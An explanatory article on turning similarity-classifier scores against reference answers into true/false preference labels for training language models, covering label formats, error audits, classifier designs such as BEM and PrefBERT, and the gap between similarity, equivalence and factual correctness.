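# Labelling preference data with a classifier that compares outputs to reference answers, and the risk of circularity

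## How outputs become true and false labels

After training a language model on a very large body of text, developers train it on judgements of its own outputs, called preference data, to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. People can supply these judgements by reading and marking outputs, but this is slow. A faster method starts with questions that already have a trusted answer, called the reference output or reference. A small trained model, the similarity classifier, scores how likely a new output is to mean the same as the reference. Outputs that score at or above a fixed threshold are labelled true (desirable), and the rest are labelled false (undesirable). Developers then train the language model on these labels.

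The developers want good answers, but the labels only record whether the classifier accepted each output. How well the labels match the quality of the answers depends on the classifier, the threshold and the references. If the same classifier also grades the model after training, the developers may never discover that some labels were wrong.

### The procedure, step by step

The example throughout is the question "When did the Great Fire of London begin?", with the reference answer "2 September 1666". The National Archives' *London Gazette reports start of Great Fire* reproduces a newspaper report of that date, which puts the outbreak at about two in the morning. Modern accounts put it shortly after midnight. Both times fall on the same day, so a reference answer that gives only the date is safe.

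1. Developers collect prompts that come with reference outputs. A person may have written the references, or another model.
2. The policy, which is the usual name for the language model in training, answers each prompt, often several times. Sampling has some randomness in it, so the answers differ.
3. The similarity classifier reads each output beside its reference, usually together with the prompt, and returns a score between 0 and 1.
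4. Developers apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an output that scores 0.8 becomes true and one that scores 0.3 becomes false.
5. The policy trains on the labelled outputs.
6. Developers evaluate the trained policy on prompts that they kept out of training. If they reuse the classifier from step 3 here, a better score may show only that the policy now produces what this classifier accepts, a problem known as circularity.

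Published work supports the separate steps better than the whole chain. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on about a million triplets of question, candidate answer and reference. They built it to grade finished models, so their results apply to step 3 but don't show what happens to a policy trained on the labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a way to train on single outputs marked good or bad. For step 4, they suggest that where feedback comes as scores, outputs above some threshold can be treated as desirable and those below it as undesirable. Their own experiments started from existing preference pairs.

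*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) converts scores into labels and trains on them, but its scores come from several evaluators rather than one similarity classifier. It labels an output desirable if its lowest score is at least 7 and undesirable if its highest score is at most 4. The evaluators must also agree closely, and all other outputs are discarded. Only 3.45% of the candidates remain, and a policy is then trained on them with KTO. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead reward a policy directly for closeness to a reference. They measure closeness with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared word sequences, and use the score in reinforcement learning without converting it to a true or false label.

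### What the method saves

Estimates of the price of a human judgement vary considerably. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put it at about $1.30 per sample, against one to two cents for a sample that language models generate and label. They inferred the human figure by dividing a reported crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it bought, and used the low end of the result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for judgements that took between ten seconds and five minutes. Difficult material takes longer, and in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to say which of two long answers to a hard question they preferred.

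After about 20 GPU hours of training, the classifier of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues takes about a fifth of a second per output on an Apple M1 processor. That is roughly two thousand times faster than a person ranking two long answers, though part of the gap arises because checking a short factual answer is easier.

This approach saves money because many reference answers already exist. Datasets for instruction tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, pair prompts with answers. Chang and colleagues took 50,000 examples from a dataset of 939,000. People had written 45.2% of the answers in that sample, and language models had written the rest. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) similarly reuses 100,000 instruction-response pairs. The saving shrinks as tasks become more open-ended. Chang and colleagues concede that a high-quality reference for a complex request can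 cost more than a preference judgement, and a request for a poem has no single right answer.

Cheap labels also stop being useful sooner than one might expect from their price. When Banerjee and colleagues trained policies on their machine-made data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and performance then levelled off or got worse. They suspect the quality of the data, since every example came from one generator and one judge. Their judge compared two outputs with each other without a reference, but using a single similarity classifier to label every output also makes all the labels depend on one judge.

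### Five answers to one question

Suppose the policy answers the question about the fire five times, and a careful person labels the answers. The instruction is to mark an output true if it gives the reference's answer, as precisely as the reference does, and adds nothing false.

| | Output | Careful label |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The fire broke out on the second of September, 1666." | true |
| B | "In 1666." | false |
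| C | "3 September 1666." | false |
| D | "2 September 1666, in a bakery in Pudding Lane." | true |
| E | "2 September 1666, in St Paul's Cathedral." | false |

A should cause no argument, and neither should C, which is one day out. The calendar does not rescue it: England still used the Julian calendar, and by the Gregorian one the fire began on 12 September. (An output with that date, marked as New Style, would be correct, and would look further from the reference than C does.)

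People are most likely to disagree about B. It is accurate but omits the day and month, so someone who marks factual truth will call it true, while someone who marks whether it matches the reference will call it false. People may also disagree about D if they are told only to check that the output "means the same" as the reference, because D contains a claim that the reference lacks. A grader who checks only the date will pass E. The reference doesn't include where the fire began, so a person needs outside knowledge to accept D and reject E.

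A written instruction settles most such cases in advance, and on factual questions the remaining disagreement can be small. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large language model label answers against references on tasks with clear right answers, and 11 people who checked a random sample agreed with it 97.5% of the time. Agreement can be much lower on tasks without clear right answers, such as summarization. Two annotators in the study by Banerjee and colleagues judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60%. A classifier cannot be more correct than the human labels that define correctness, and on tasks like summarization it is unclear how far those labels can be trusted.

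### Pairs and single records

The labelled outputs have to reach the training program in one of two formats. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs: a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one. KTO learns from single records: a prompt, one output (the "completion") and a label. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a widely used training library, sets out both. With the fire question they look like this:

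| Format | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired (DPO) | prompt, chosen, rejected | "When did the Great Fire of London begin?"; chosen: output A; rejected: output C |
| Unpaired (KTO) | prompt, completion, label | "When did the Great Fire of London begin?"; completion: output C; label: False |

A similarity classifier with a threshold yields single records directly, since it scores and labels each output separately. Pairs require at least two outputs for the same prompt and a rule for choosing between them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common rule that takes the highest-scoring output as chosen and the lowest as rejected, though there the scores come from a judge model. The rule does not ensure that the chosen output is good. If the policy produced only B and C, for example, "In 1666" would be the preferred answer.

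Converting in the other direction, from pairs to single labels, can mark correct outputs as bad. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* automatically splits each pair into two records, labelling the chosen output True and the rejected one False. If someone preferred A to D because A was shorter, D would be labelled False although everything in it is correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues split their pairs in this way and call the assumption naive. KTO nonetheless matched or beat DPO in their experiments, on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. *Bathys* (2026) also trained web-search agents with both KTO and DPO from one pool of examples, and KTO produced the better model. Its desirable examples had to be complete, backed by evidence and valid in their use of tools, so the result is evidence about the format and has little bearing on labels from a similarity classifier.

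Both DPO and KTO measure how far the policy has moved from a fixed copy of a model, which papers call the "reference model" or "reference policy". This model has nothing to do with reference outputs. It is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training, which is also the default in Hugging Face's trainer, so "frozen starting model" is a clearer name. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists a family of "reference-free" alignment methods, which do without the frozen starting model. A developer could use one of them and still take every label from a comparison with reference answers.

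### Counting the errors

To learn how good the labels are, developers need an audit set: a sample of outputs that people label without seeing the classifier's scores. Suppose it holds 100 outputs, and the results are these:

| | Classifier: true | Classifier: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: good | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People: bad | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a bad output with the label true, such as E if the classifier lets it through. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that get in, here 8 of 40, or 20%. A false rejection is a good output with the label false, and the false rejection rate is 6 of 60, or 10%. (Many papers write "false positive", but in work on detecting hallucinations the positive class is often the hallucination, and the term then means the opposite.)

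Precision, the share of outputs labelled true that are good, is 54 of 62, or 87%. Recall, the share of good outputs that the classifier labels true, is 54 of 60, or 90%. For training, precision is the more direct worry, because the 8 false acceptances are among the 62 outputs that the policy learns to imitate. The 6 false rejections also matter, because they are good answers among the 38 outputs that KTO will make less likely.

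Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 86% in this example, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78% accuracy on 100 held-out human judgements for a small classifier that decides whether two generated responses mean the same thing. The classifier made 22 mistakes, but the accuracy figure alone does not show how many were false acceptances.

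Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are good. If both error rates stay the same but the questions get harder, so that only 10 in 100 of the policy's outputs are good, the classifier accepts 9 good outputs and 18 bad ones. Precision falls from 87% to 33%. An audit on easy prompts can therefore greatly overstate the precision of labels on hard ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. Two labellers who both say "true" most of the time will often agree even if neither reads the outputs. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, then

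κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the first audit set, people rate 60% of outputs "good" and the classifier labels 62% "true", so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.524. With observed agreement p_o = 0.86, kappa is 0.71. In the harder set, agreement falls only to 81%, but kappa falls to 0.40.

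The same thing happens with real labels. On the helpfulness task of Banerjee and colleagues, two people agreed on 80% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. Two language models judging the same kind of comparison agreed on 84%, but their kappa was 0.44. These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 52% for the people and 71% for the models. The models' verdicts fell more heavily on one side, so they were more likely to agree by chance.

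## How a similarity classifier is built and trained

The error rates that an audit reveals depend largely on how the classifier compares two texts. The simplest comparison needs no trained model. Token F1, for many years a standard measure in question answering, counts the words that an output shares with its reference:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference).

Output C, "3 September 1666", shares two of its three words with "2 September 1666" and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Output A, "The fire broke out on the second of September, 1666", shares the same two words but is ten words long, so it scores 4/13, or 0.31. That is the lowest score of the five outputs, although the answer is correct. Many programs drop words like "the" and "of" before counting, which raises A to about 0.5, still below C. Any threshold low enough to accept A will also accept C. Developers train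 a classifier to score A above C.

### From two texts to one score

Most similarity classifiers start from an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

1. The program joins the output, the reference and usually the question into one string, with a marker at the start and separators between the parts.
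2. The encoder splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. Every vector depends on all the other tokens, so the vector for "3" in the output can reflect the "2" in the reference.
3. Pooling reduces these vectors to a single vector, h. Some programs take the vector at the start marker, and others average all of them. In the standard version of BERT, h has 768 numbers.
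4. A linear layer multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The result, z, can be any number.
5. A sigmoid function turns z into a score s between 0 and 1.

In symbols:

h = pool(encoder(output, reference, question))

z = w · h + b

s = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the score is 0.5. A z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

Training adjusts w, b and normally the encoder's own weights. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it isn't. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is binary cross-entropy:

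L = −(1/N) Σ [ y_i log s_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_i) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any example. Suppose the classifier gives both A and C a score of 0.8. A has the label 1, so its loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. C has the label 0, so its loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If C's score were 0.99, its loss would be 4.61. The loss grows without limit as C's score approaches 1, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss than hesitant ones.

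Developers still use this head and loss. The verifier for mathematics problems in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) has a sigmoid output and learns by binary cross-entropy from 16 sampled answers to each of about 7,300 questions. The labels come from comparing each answer with the known solution. Unlike a similarity classifier, which always has the reference in its input, the verifier has no solution to compare with when it helps to choose among a model's answers to a new problem.

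### Similarity without training for the task

Using an off-the-shelf sentence encoder requires fewer resources. The encoder turns the output into one vector, u, and the reference into another, v, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (|u| |v|). Because the encoder processes each text separately, the vector for C has to summarize the whole answer before the comparison, and a date that is off by one day changes that vector very little.

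Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested how well a general-purpose encoder separates correct answers from copies rewritten to change only the key fact. It barely separated them, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 over 1,000 pairs. Vectors taken from inside a language model did hardly better, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 for contradictory answers that ended in the same words.

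BERTScore, another widely used measure, pairs each token in one text with the token in the other whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. This helps it match synonyms, which token F1 misses. On C it has the same weakness as the cosine, because "September" and "1666" match exactly and "3" closely matches "2".

Entailment models come closer to measuring what developers want to know. Such a model takes two texts and predicts whether the first guarantees the truth of the second, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, output D, which adds the bakery in Pudding Lane, entails the reference date, but the date does not entail D. This can help with labelling, because a developer who requires only that the output entail the reference will accept D and reject B ("In 1666"), as the careful person did. A developer who requires entailment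 in both directions will also reject D.

Entailment models handle short answers poorly. When Hoche and colleagues tested one on pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, the mean score was only 0.29. When they compared a full correct sentence with the bare reference answer from a dataset, the mean was 0.27. Developers train these models on complete, well-formed sentences, and "2 September 1666" is a fragment. Output A and its reference are such a pair, so an entailment model may well reject the output.

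Their remedy was to train an encoder on answers to the same question. Each training example has three parts: a correct answer, a second correct answer in other words, and a wrong answer. The loss is

max(0, cos(correct, wrong) − cos(correct, other correct) + 0.2),

which falls to zero once the two correct answers are closer to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong answer usually shares its topic and much of its wording with the right one, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving weight to the fact that differs. The purpose was to estimate a model's uncertainty from the disagreement among its answers, and the resulting scores do not measure label accuracy. Still, the trained encoder improved 120 of 126 comparisons with existing methods.

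It was also about thirty times faster than the entailment model, but that speed helps little when labelling outputs. The saving comes from comparing 20 answers with one another, where an entailment model must process every pair jointly, while separate encoding takes only one pass per answer. With a single reference per prompt, joint encoding also takes one pass per output, so there is little reason to give up the direct comparison of "3" with "2" in step 2.

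### What counts as equivalent

The classifier learns to judge equivalence from labelled examples, so somebody has to define equivalence first. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines it in one direction, where a candidate may replace the reference if it has at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. By this standard, B fails and D can pass.

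The researchers applied the definition to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Question-answering systems supplied candidate answers by copying words from the passages, and the researchers excluded every candidate identical to a reference. Human raters saw the question, passage, reference and candidate. They first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer and, if not, whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information. Two people rating the same example agreed 92% of the time.

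The collection has 23,260 ratings. The training set contains 9,090 of them, one per example. The researchers used it to train BEM (short for "BERT matching"), a 110-million-parameter classifier that follows the five steps above. Training took a single pass through the data and less than five minutes on a Google TPU v2 processor. The table shows the share of test examples on which each method agreed with the raters. The right-hand column uses the threshold that worked best on the training data.

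| Method | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

No candidate in the test is identical to its reference, so exact match rejects them all and still gets more than half right. That score is the baseline for the other figures. Token F1 gains seven points from a better threshold, so part of BEM's apparent lead came from a poorly chosen threshold. BEM still leads by another seven points, which is a better estimate of what training adds.

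Some of the gain comes from including the question in the input. On the answers of one system, BEM reached 89.3% accuracy with only the candidate and the reference, and 90.7% with the question added. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring most, but not if it is about buildings. Adding the Wikipedia passage lowered accuracy to 89.5%, perhaps because few training examples depended on it. Bulian and colleagues left the passage out, so the raters had evidence that BEM lacks. The researchers' check found that this matters in only 2–3% of cases, but output E is one of them because its error can be detected only with outside knowledge.

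Distinguishing the reference from the other text matters more. A symmetric version of BEM, which ignores this distinction, reached only 84.6%. A developer who accidentally swaps the two texts would get plausible scores but worse labels.

BEM's training set is small by current standards. The classifier that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained in 2026 takes the same three inputs but was trained on about a hundred times as many examples, labelled by a large language model instead of raters. BEM generalised fairly well to a harder set of questions. Its verdicts matched a manual check on 87% of 300 answers, though it tended to accept generated answers that were more specific than the reference.

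### How small the classifier can be

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses no encoder. Its classifier keeps the linear layer and the sigmoid, which together make a logistic regression, but replaces h with features computed from the words. One feature is token F1, and others record which words occur, with more weight on rare ones. Two further classifiers predict the type of question (who, when, how and so on) and which of seven rules for accepting an answer applies.

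The rules come mostly from trivia competitions, where contestants complain about inconsistent judging. One rule allows well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation. Such rules are needed because token F1 gives the same score, 0.5, to "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and to "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", although a quiz judge would accept the name and reject the year.

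To train PEDANTS, Li and colleagues combined BEM's 9,090 examples with new ones that GPT-4 wrote, and had GPT-4 assign a question type and a rule to each. PEDANTS is 5 megabytes in size and judges 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost $120 for the same number. PEDANTS agreed with human annotators more often than a fine-tuned encoder did on short factual answers, but less often on long ones, where it helps to recognize related words. PEDANTS cannot relate words outside its training vocabulary. If "cold" and "chilly" did not occur there, it relies on counting shared words.

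This is a handicap for the fire question. Strict date matching should catch C, but a program that does not connect "second" with "2" may reject A for the same reason.

### Ratings in place of yes and no

Some scorers learn from graded human ratings. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), a metric for evaluating generated text, joins the reference and the output and encodes them together with BERT. A linear layer then predicts the rating without a sigmoid, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings.

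Ratings were scarce because the main source, an annual translation contest, provided only 5,360 training examples for the 2017 test and 147,691 by 2019. Sellam and colleagues therefore added an intermediate stage of training on 6.5 million artificial pairs. They paired 1.8 million Wikipedia passages with altered versions, which they made by masking words and using BERT to fill the gaps, translating passages into another language and back, or deleting words at random. BERT then learned to predict several automatic scores for each pair, including BLEU, BERTScore and the output of an entailment model.

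On the 2017 data, BLEURT's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.77 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU. In an experiment with the artificial training, learning to predict entailment or BERTScore improved the result, while learning to predict BLEU or ROUGE, another count of shared word sequences, made it worse. Removing the word "not" from a sentence shows why. A count of shared words gives the altered copy a nearly perfect score, but an entailment model should classify the pair as a contradiction.

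A good measure of translation quality is not necessarily a good labeller. On the test data of Bulian and colleagues, a later version of BLEURT agreed with the raters only 73.0% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, slightly less than token F1. BLEURT's training gives 0.5 no special meaning, so some of this shortfall is again due to the choice of threshold.

PrefBERT applies a similar idea to long answers. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from ModernBERT, a newer encoder, and trained a scorer of 150 million parameters on about 19,000 examples. Each has a reference, a generated answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. The examples come from two existing datasets, one of long free-form answers and one, called MOCHA, of medium to long answers. A rating q becomes a target between 0 and 1:

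r = (q − 1) / 4,

so that a 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 1. The network then follows the steps above, sigmoid included, except that its input leaves out the question. The loss is the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (s_i − r_i)².

PrefBERT is therefore a regressor, a model that predicts a quantity. A score of 0.75 from PrefBERT means a predicted rating of 4, while the same score from BEM is an estimated probability that a rater would call the answer equivalent. Li and colleagues mainly used PrefBERT's score as a reward in training a policy, which requires no threshold. A developer who wants true and false labels has to add a threshold, and setting it at 0.5 would accept answers with a predicted rating of 3. The PEDANTS experiments, which also used MOCHA, counted an answer as correct only if its rating was at least 4, which corresponds to 0.75 on PrefBERT's scale.

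A rating also mixes several qualities. A clumsy but accurate answer and a fluent one with a wrong date may both deserve a 3, and no threshold can then separate them.

The choice of loss also affects how strongly training corrects a score that is badly wrong. Suppose C should get 0 and the scorer gives it 0.99. Under binary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to z is s − y, or 0.99. Under squared error, it is 2(s − r) · s(1 − s), or about 0.02. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so squared error barely moves the score. Binary cross-entropy is therefore usually the safer choice for yes-or-no labels.

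### GPT-judge and its successors

GPT-judge is often mentioned alongside these classifiers, but it judges from only the question and the answer, without a reference. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made it to grade answers to *TruthfulQA*, their benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on triples of question, answer and label.

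The researchers trained GPT-judge on about 6,900 true and false reference answers that they had written, and on some 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. These examples covered all the benchmark's questions, so GPT-judge learned the answers to a fixed list of questions during training. The researchers did not intend it for any others.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Lin and colleagues trained it on the answers of some model families and measured its agreement with human labels on a family they had held out. They reported 90–96% accuracy, including 90% on UnifiedQA, a model of a different design. They also reported 89.5% on answers written by a person. In the full results, accuracy fell to 79.8% on GPT-3's answers to a prompt that drew out longer replies. The figure for human answers is also weaker than it looks, because 94% of those answers were true, so labelling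 all of them true would have scored 94%.

In the same experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-3 as a similarity classifier, which predicts whether two answers mean the same. They used it to check whether each output was closer to a true reference answer or a false one. It agreed with people on 81.0% of the human answers but on only 67.1% of those from the largest UnifiedQA model, where GPT-judge reached 91.1%. This is a poor result for comparison with references, but GPT-judge had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of labelled answers to the test questions, while the similarity model had trained on other, similar questions.

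These figures are now historical because OpenAI has shut down the GPT-3 models on which GPT-judge ran. One replacement, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, rebuilds the judge on an open model and, like GPT-judge, is meant only for this benchmark. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts GPT-4 with the question, the output and lists of correct and incorrect reference answers, so the references are in the judge's input rather than its training data. GPT-4 decides which list the output matches better, and uses its own knowledge if the output matches neither. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes a newer version of the benchmark that needs no judge, because the tested model picks between one correct and one incorrect answer.

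Prompted judges are common outside this benchmark too. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the question, the reference and the output, and has it answer "YES" or "NO". Two judges from other model families re-mark some of the outputs as a check. A prompt can also state the standard, as in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), where the judge is instructed to treat the reference as always correct and to compare only the final answer. A developer can rewrite such an instruction in a minute, whereas changing BEM's standard means collecting new labels. Small classifiers remain attractive when there are millions of outputs to label, because they are much cheaper to run.

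### Names, numbers, dates and negation

A trained classifier most clearly outperforms token overlap when two answers express the same meaning in different words. Bulian and colleagues' SQuAD examples include "Napoleon" for "Napoleon's" and "0.5–1.4 m" for "50–140 cm", both of which get a token F1 of zero. Yet "P is not equal to NP" gets 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", because the two use almost the same words even though they make different claims.

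Trained classifiers also misjudge such near misses. Li and colleagues examined 63 mistakes by each of seven scoring methods. BERTScore and the fine-tuned encoder often accepted pairs such as apple and pear, king and queen, or left and right. Words that occur in similar sentences have similar vectors, and fine-tuning had not fully corrected this. The problem was worst when both texts were short, because there was little else to compare. Classifiers can also confuse similar names, and sometimes people can't decide whether those match either. The judges on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* rejected "endoscope" for the expected answer "laparoscope", and later reversed the ruling.

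Even GPT-4 misjudged some dates, accepting "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question asked for a specific date. Output B is incomplete in the same way. Output C is probably harder for a classifier like BEM, whose training examples came from systems that copy their answers from a passage. Those systems produce "3 September" only if the passage contains it, so the training data are unlikely to include many dates that are wrong by one day.

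The difficulty in comparing numbers is often deciding what counts as a match. Whether 3.14 matches a reference of 3.14159 depends on how much precision the question calls for, and a yes-or-no label does not record that. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that earlier work on verifiers excluded such cases from the task. Its method infers the unstated conventions from a verifier's repeated mistakes.

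Negation is easy to illustrate, but there is less evidence on it. "The fire did not begin on 2 September 1666" contains the whole reference and has a token F1 of 0.5, compared with 0.31 for A. An encoder that processes both texts together can in principle account for "not", but training on judgements does not guarantee this. Prometheus 2, an open language model fine-tuned to evaluate answers, made mistakes over whether "Yes" and "No" were equivalent.

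Developers can check for these weaknesses before they label anything by changing one name, digit or date in each reference, or inserting a "not", and scoring the altered copies against the originals, much as Hoche and colleagues did with general-purpose encoders. If the altered copies still average 0.91, as they did in that experiment, almost any workable threshold will label outputs like C as good answers. Developers can also add the altered copies to the classifier's training data with the label 0.

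## Similarity to a reference is not the same as correctness

Better training can teach a classifier to notice a changed digit or an inserted "not". Some wrong labels would remain even if it compared texts perfectly, because developers want good answers and a comparison shows only how an output relates to its reference. People easily confuse four relations here:

- An output is similar to its reference if some function of the two texts, such as token F1 or the cosine of their vectors, gives them a high score. The question and the facts play no part.
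- An output is equivalent to its reference if it meets the standard that Bulian and colleagues gave their raters: all the relevant information, and nothing misleading or excessive.
- An output is correct if none of its specific claims is false. This depends on the world, so an output can be correct when no reference exists.
- A person prefers one output to another if they choose it when they see both. This depends on the other output and on the person.

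With the reference "2 September 1666", the five outputs about the Great Fire compare as follows:

| | Output | Token F1 | Equivalent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The fire broke out on the second of September, 1666." | 0.31 | yes | yes |
| B | "In 1666." | 0.40 | no | yes |
| C | "3 September 1666." | 0.67 | no | no |
| D | "2 September 1666, in a bakery in Pudding Lane." | 0.50 | yes | yes |
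| E | "2 September 1666, in St Paul's Cathedral." | 0.60 | no | no |

The two false outputs have the highest token F1. The table has no column for preference because a preference compares two outputs. Someone who knows the date would choose A over C, but someone who doesn't might choose E over A, since E is worded just as confidently and has more detail. The choice between A and D is a matter of taste.

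Real datasets contain sharper cases. Bulian and colleagues count "He never graduated from the university" as equivalent to the reference "no", although they share no words, while their raters rejected "June" when the reference was "every June". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, describe a question about the largest city in Ohio whose references still name Cleveland. The answer "Cleveland" would be similar and equivalent to the reference, but false. Anyone who wanted to know the largest city would prefer the correct answer, "Columbus", which is neither similar nor equivalent to the reference.

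Correctness and preference also differ. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "What is the capital of France?" with "I am not sure". This reply contains no false claim, so it is correct by the definition above, but hardly anyone would prefer it to "Paris". Feng and colleagues avoid this result by counting a response as correct only if it also answers the question, and they leave refusals unlabelled.

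A similarity classifier usually learns to detect equivalence, because its training labels record equivalence. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instructed their labelling model to mark a response correct only if its final answer was semantically equivalent to the reference, and not to use outside knowledge, so "correct" in their labels means "equivalent to the reference". A developer who uses such a classifier to produce preference data is treating equivalence as a sign of correctness, or of what people would prefer.

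### Unsupported claims and false claims

Valjakka and colleagues formalise two criteria that lead to the same yes-or-no label, "hallucination" or not. Let R be the reference answers. R ⊨ c means that they give enough evidence for a claim c, R ⊭ c that they do not, and R ⊨ ¬c that they contradict it. The criteria are

reference faithfulness: y = 1 if the answer has some claim c with R ⊭ c

factual correctness: y = 1 if the answer has some claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some claim that is specific enough to check and false

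where y = 1 means that the answer is a hallucination. The difference lies in true claims that the reference does not mention. These fail the test of faithfulness and pass the test of factual correctness.

The two criteria disagree only on output D. The reference doesn't mention a bakery, so D counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion, but the detail it adds is true. C and E fail both criteria. The faithfulness criterion correctly rejects E without requiring any knowledge of where the fire began, but only because it rejects every added detail, true or false.

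B passes both tests because everything in it is true and follows from the reference. Unlike equivalence, neither test requires an answer to be complete. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that check each direction separately with one that checks both. A judge that splits the output into claims and looks for each one in the reference would flag D and E but not B. A judge that splits the reference into claims and looks for each one in the output would flag B but not D or E. The judge that does both comes closest to testing equivalence, although it would still reject D.

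### The same answers under both criteria

To measure how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues took about 100 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, which has simple factual questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and TruthfulQA. Three open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled them all for factual correctness, starting from the reference and consulting other sources when the reference was not enough to judge a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of these, a kappa of 0.81. The first annotator labelled 499 answers correct and 401 incorrect.

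What the study calls a "false positive" is a false rejection in the terms used here.

The researchers then had language models label the same answers under two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The correctness prompt stated that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. The researchers also tested strict entailment, using an 11-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the reference entails each answer and rejecting answers below 0.5. The table gives results for the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, 166 correct and 134 incorrect. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

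| Labeller | Kappa | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 110 | 1 | 98% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.78 | 20 | 13 | 92% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 27 | 16 | 90% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.76 | 17 | 18 | 89% | 87% |
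| Strict entailment | 0.05 | 155 | 1 | 92% | 46% |

The correctness prompt gave a better kappa because GPT-5.4 rejected far fewer correct answers, but it also accepted 13 wrong ones, compared with 1 under the faithfulness prompt. A developer who trains only on accepted outputs might therefore choose the faithfulness prompt, even though it rejects two thirds of the correct answers. The faithfulness prompt is much worse for KTO, which also learns from rejected outputs, because 110 of the 243 outputs it marks as undesirable are correct.

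GPT-5.4 did worst on Mistral-7B's answers, rejecting 144 of the 147 correct ones under the faithfulness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 was far less strict with the same prompt. Two capable judges can therefore apply different criteria when given the same instruction, and a developer would discover this only by comparing their labels with human labels.

Strict entailment rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers from the three generators, and kappa stayed below 0.4 even with the best threshold for each generator. D would fail this test too. Valjakka and colleagues did not try entailment in the opposite direction, which would accept D and also E.

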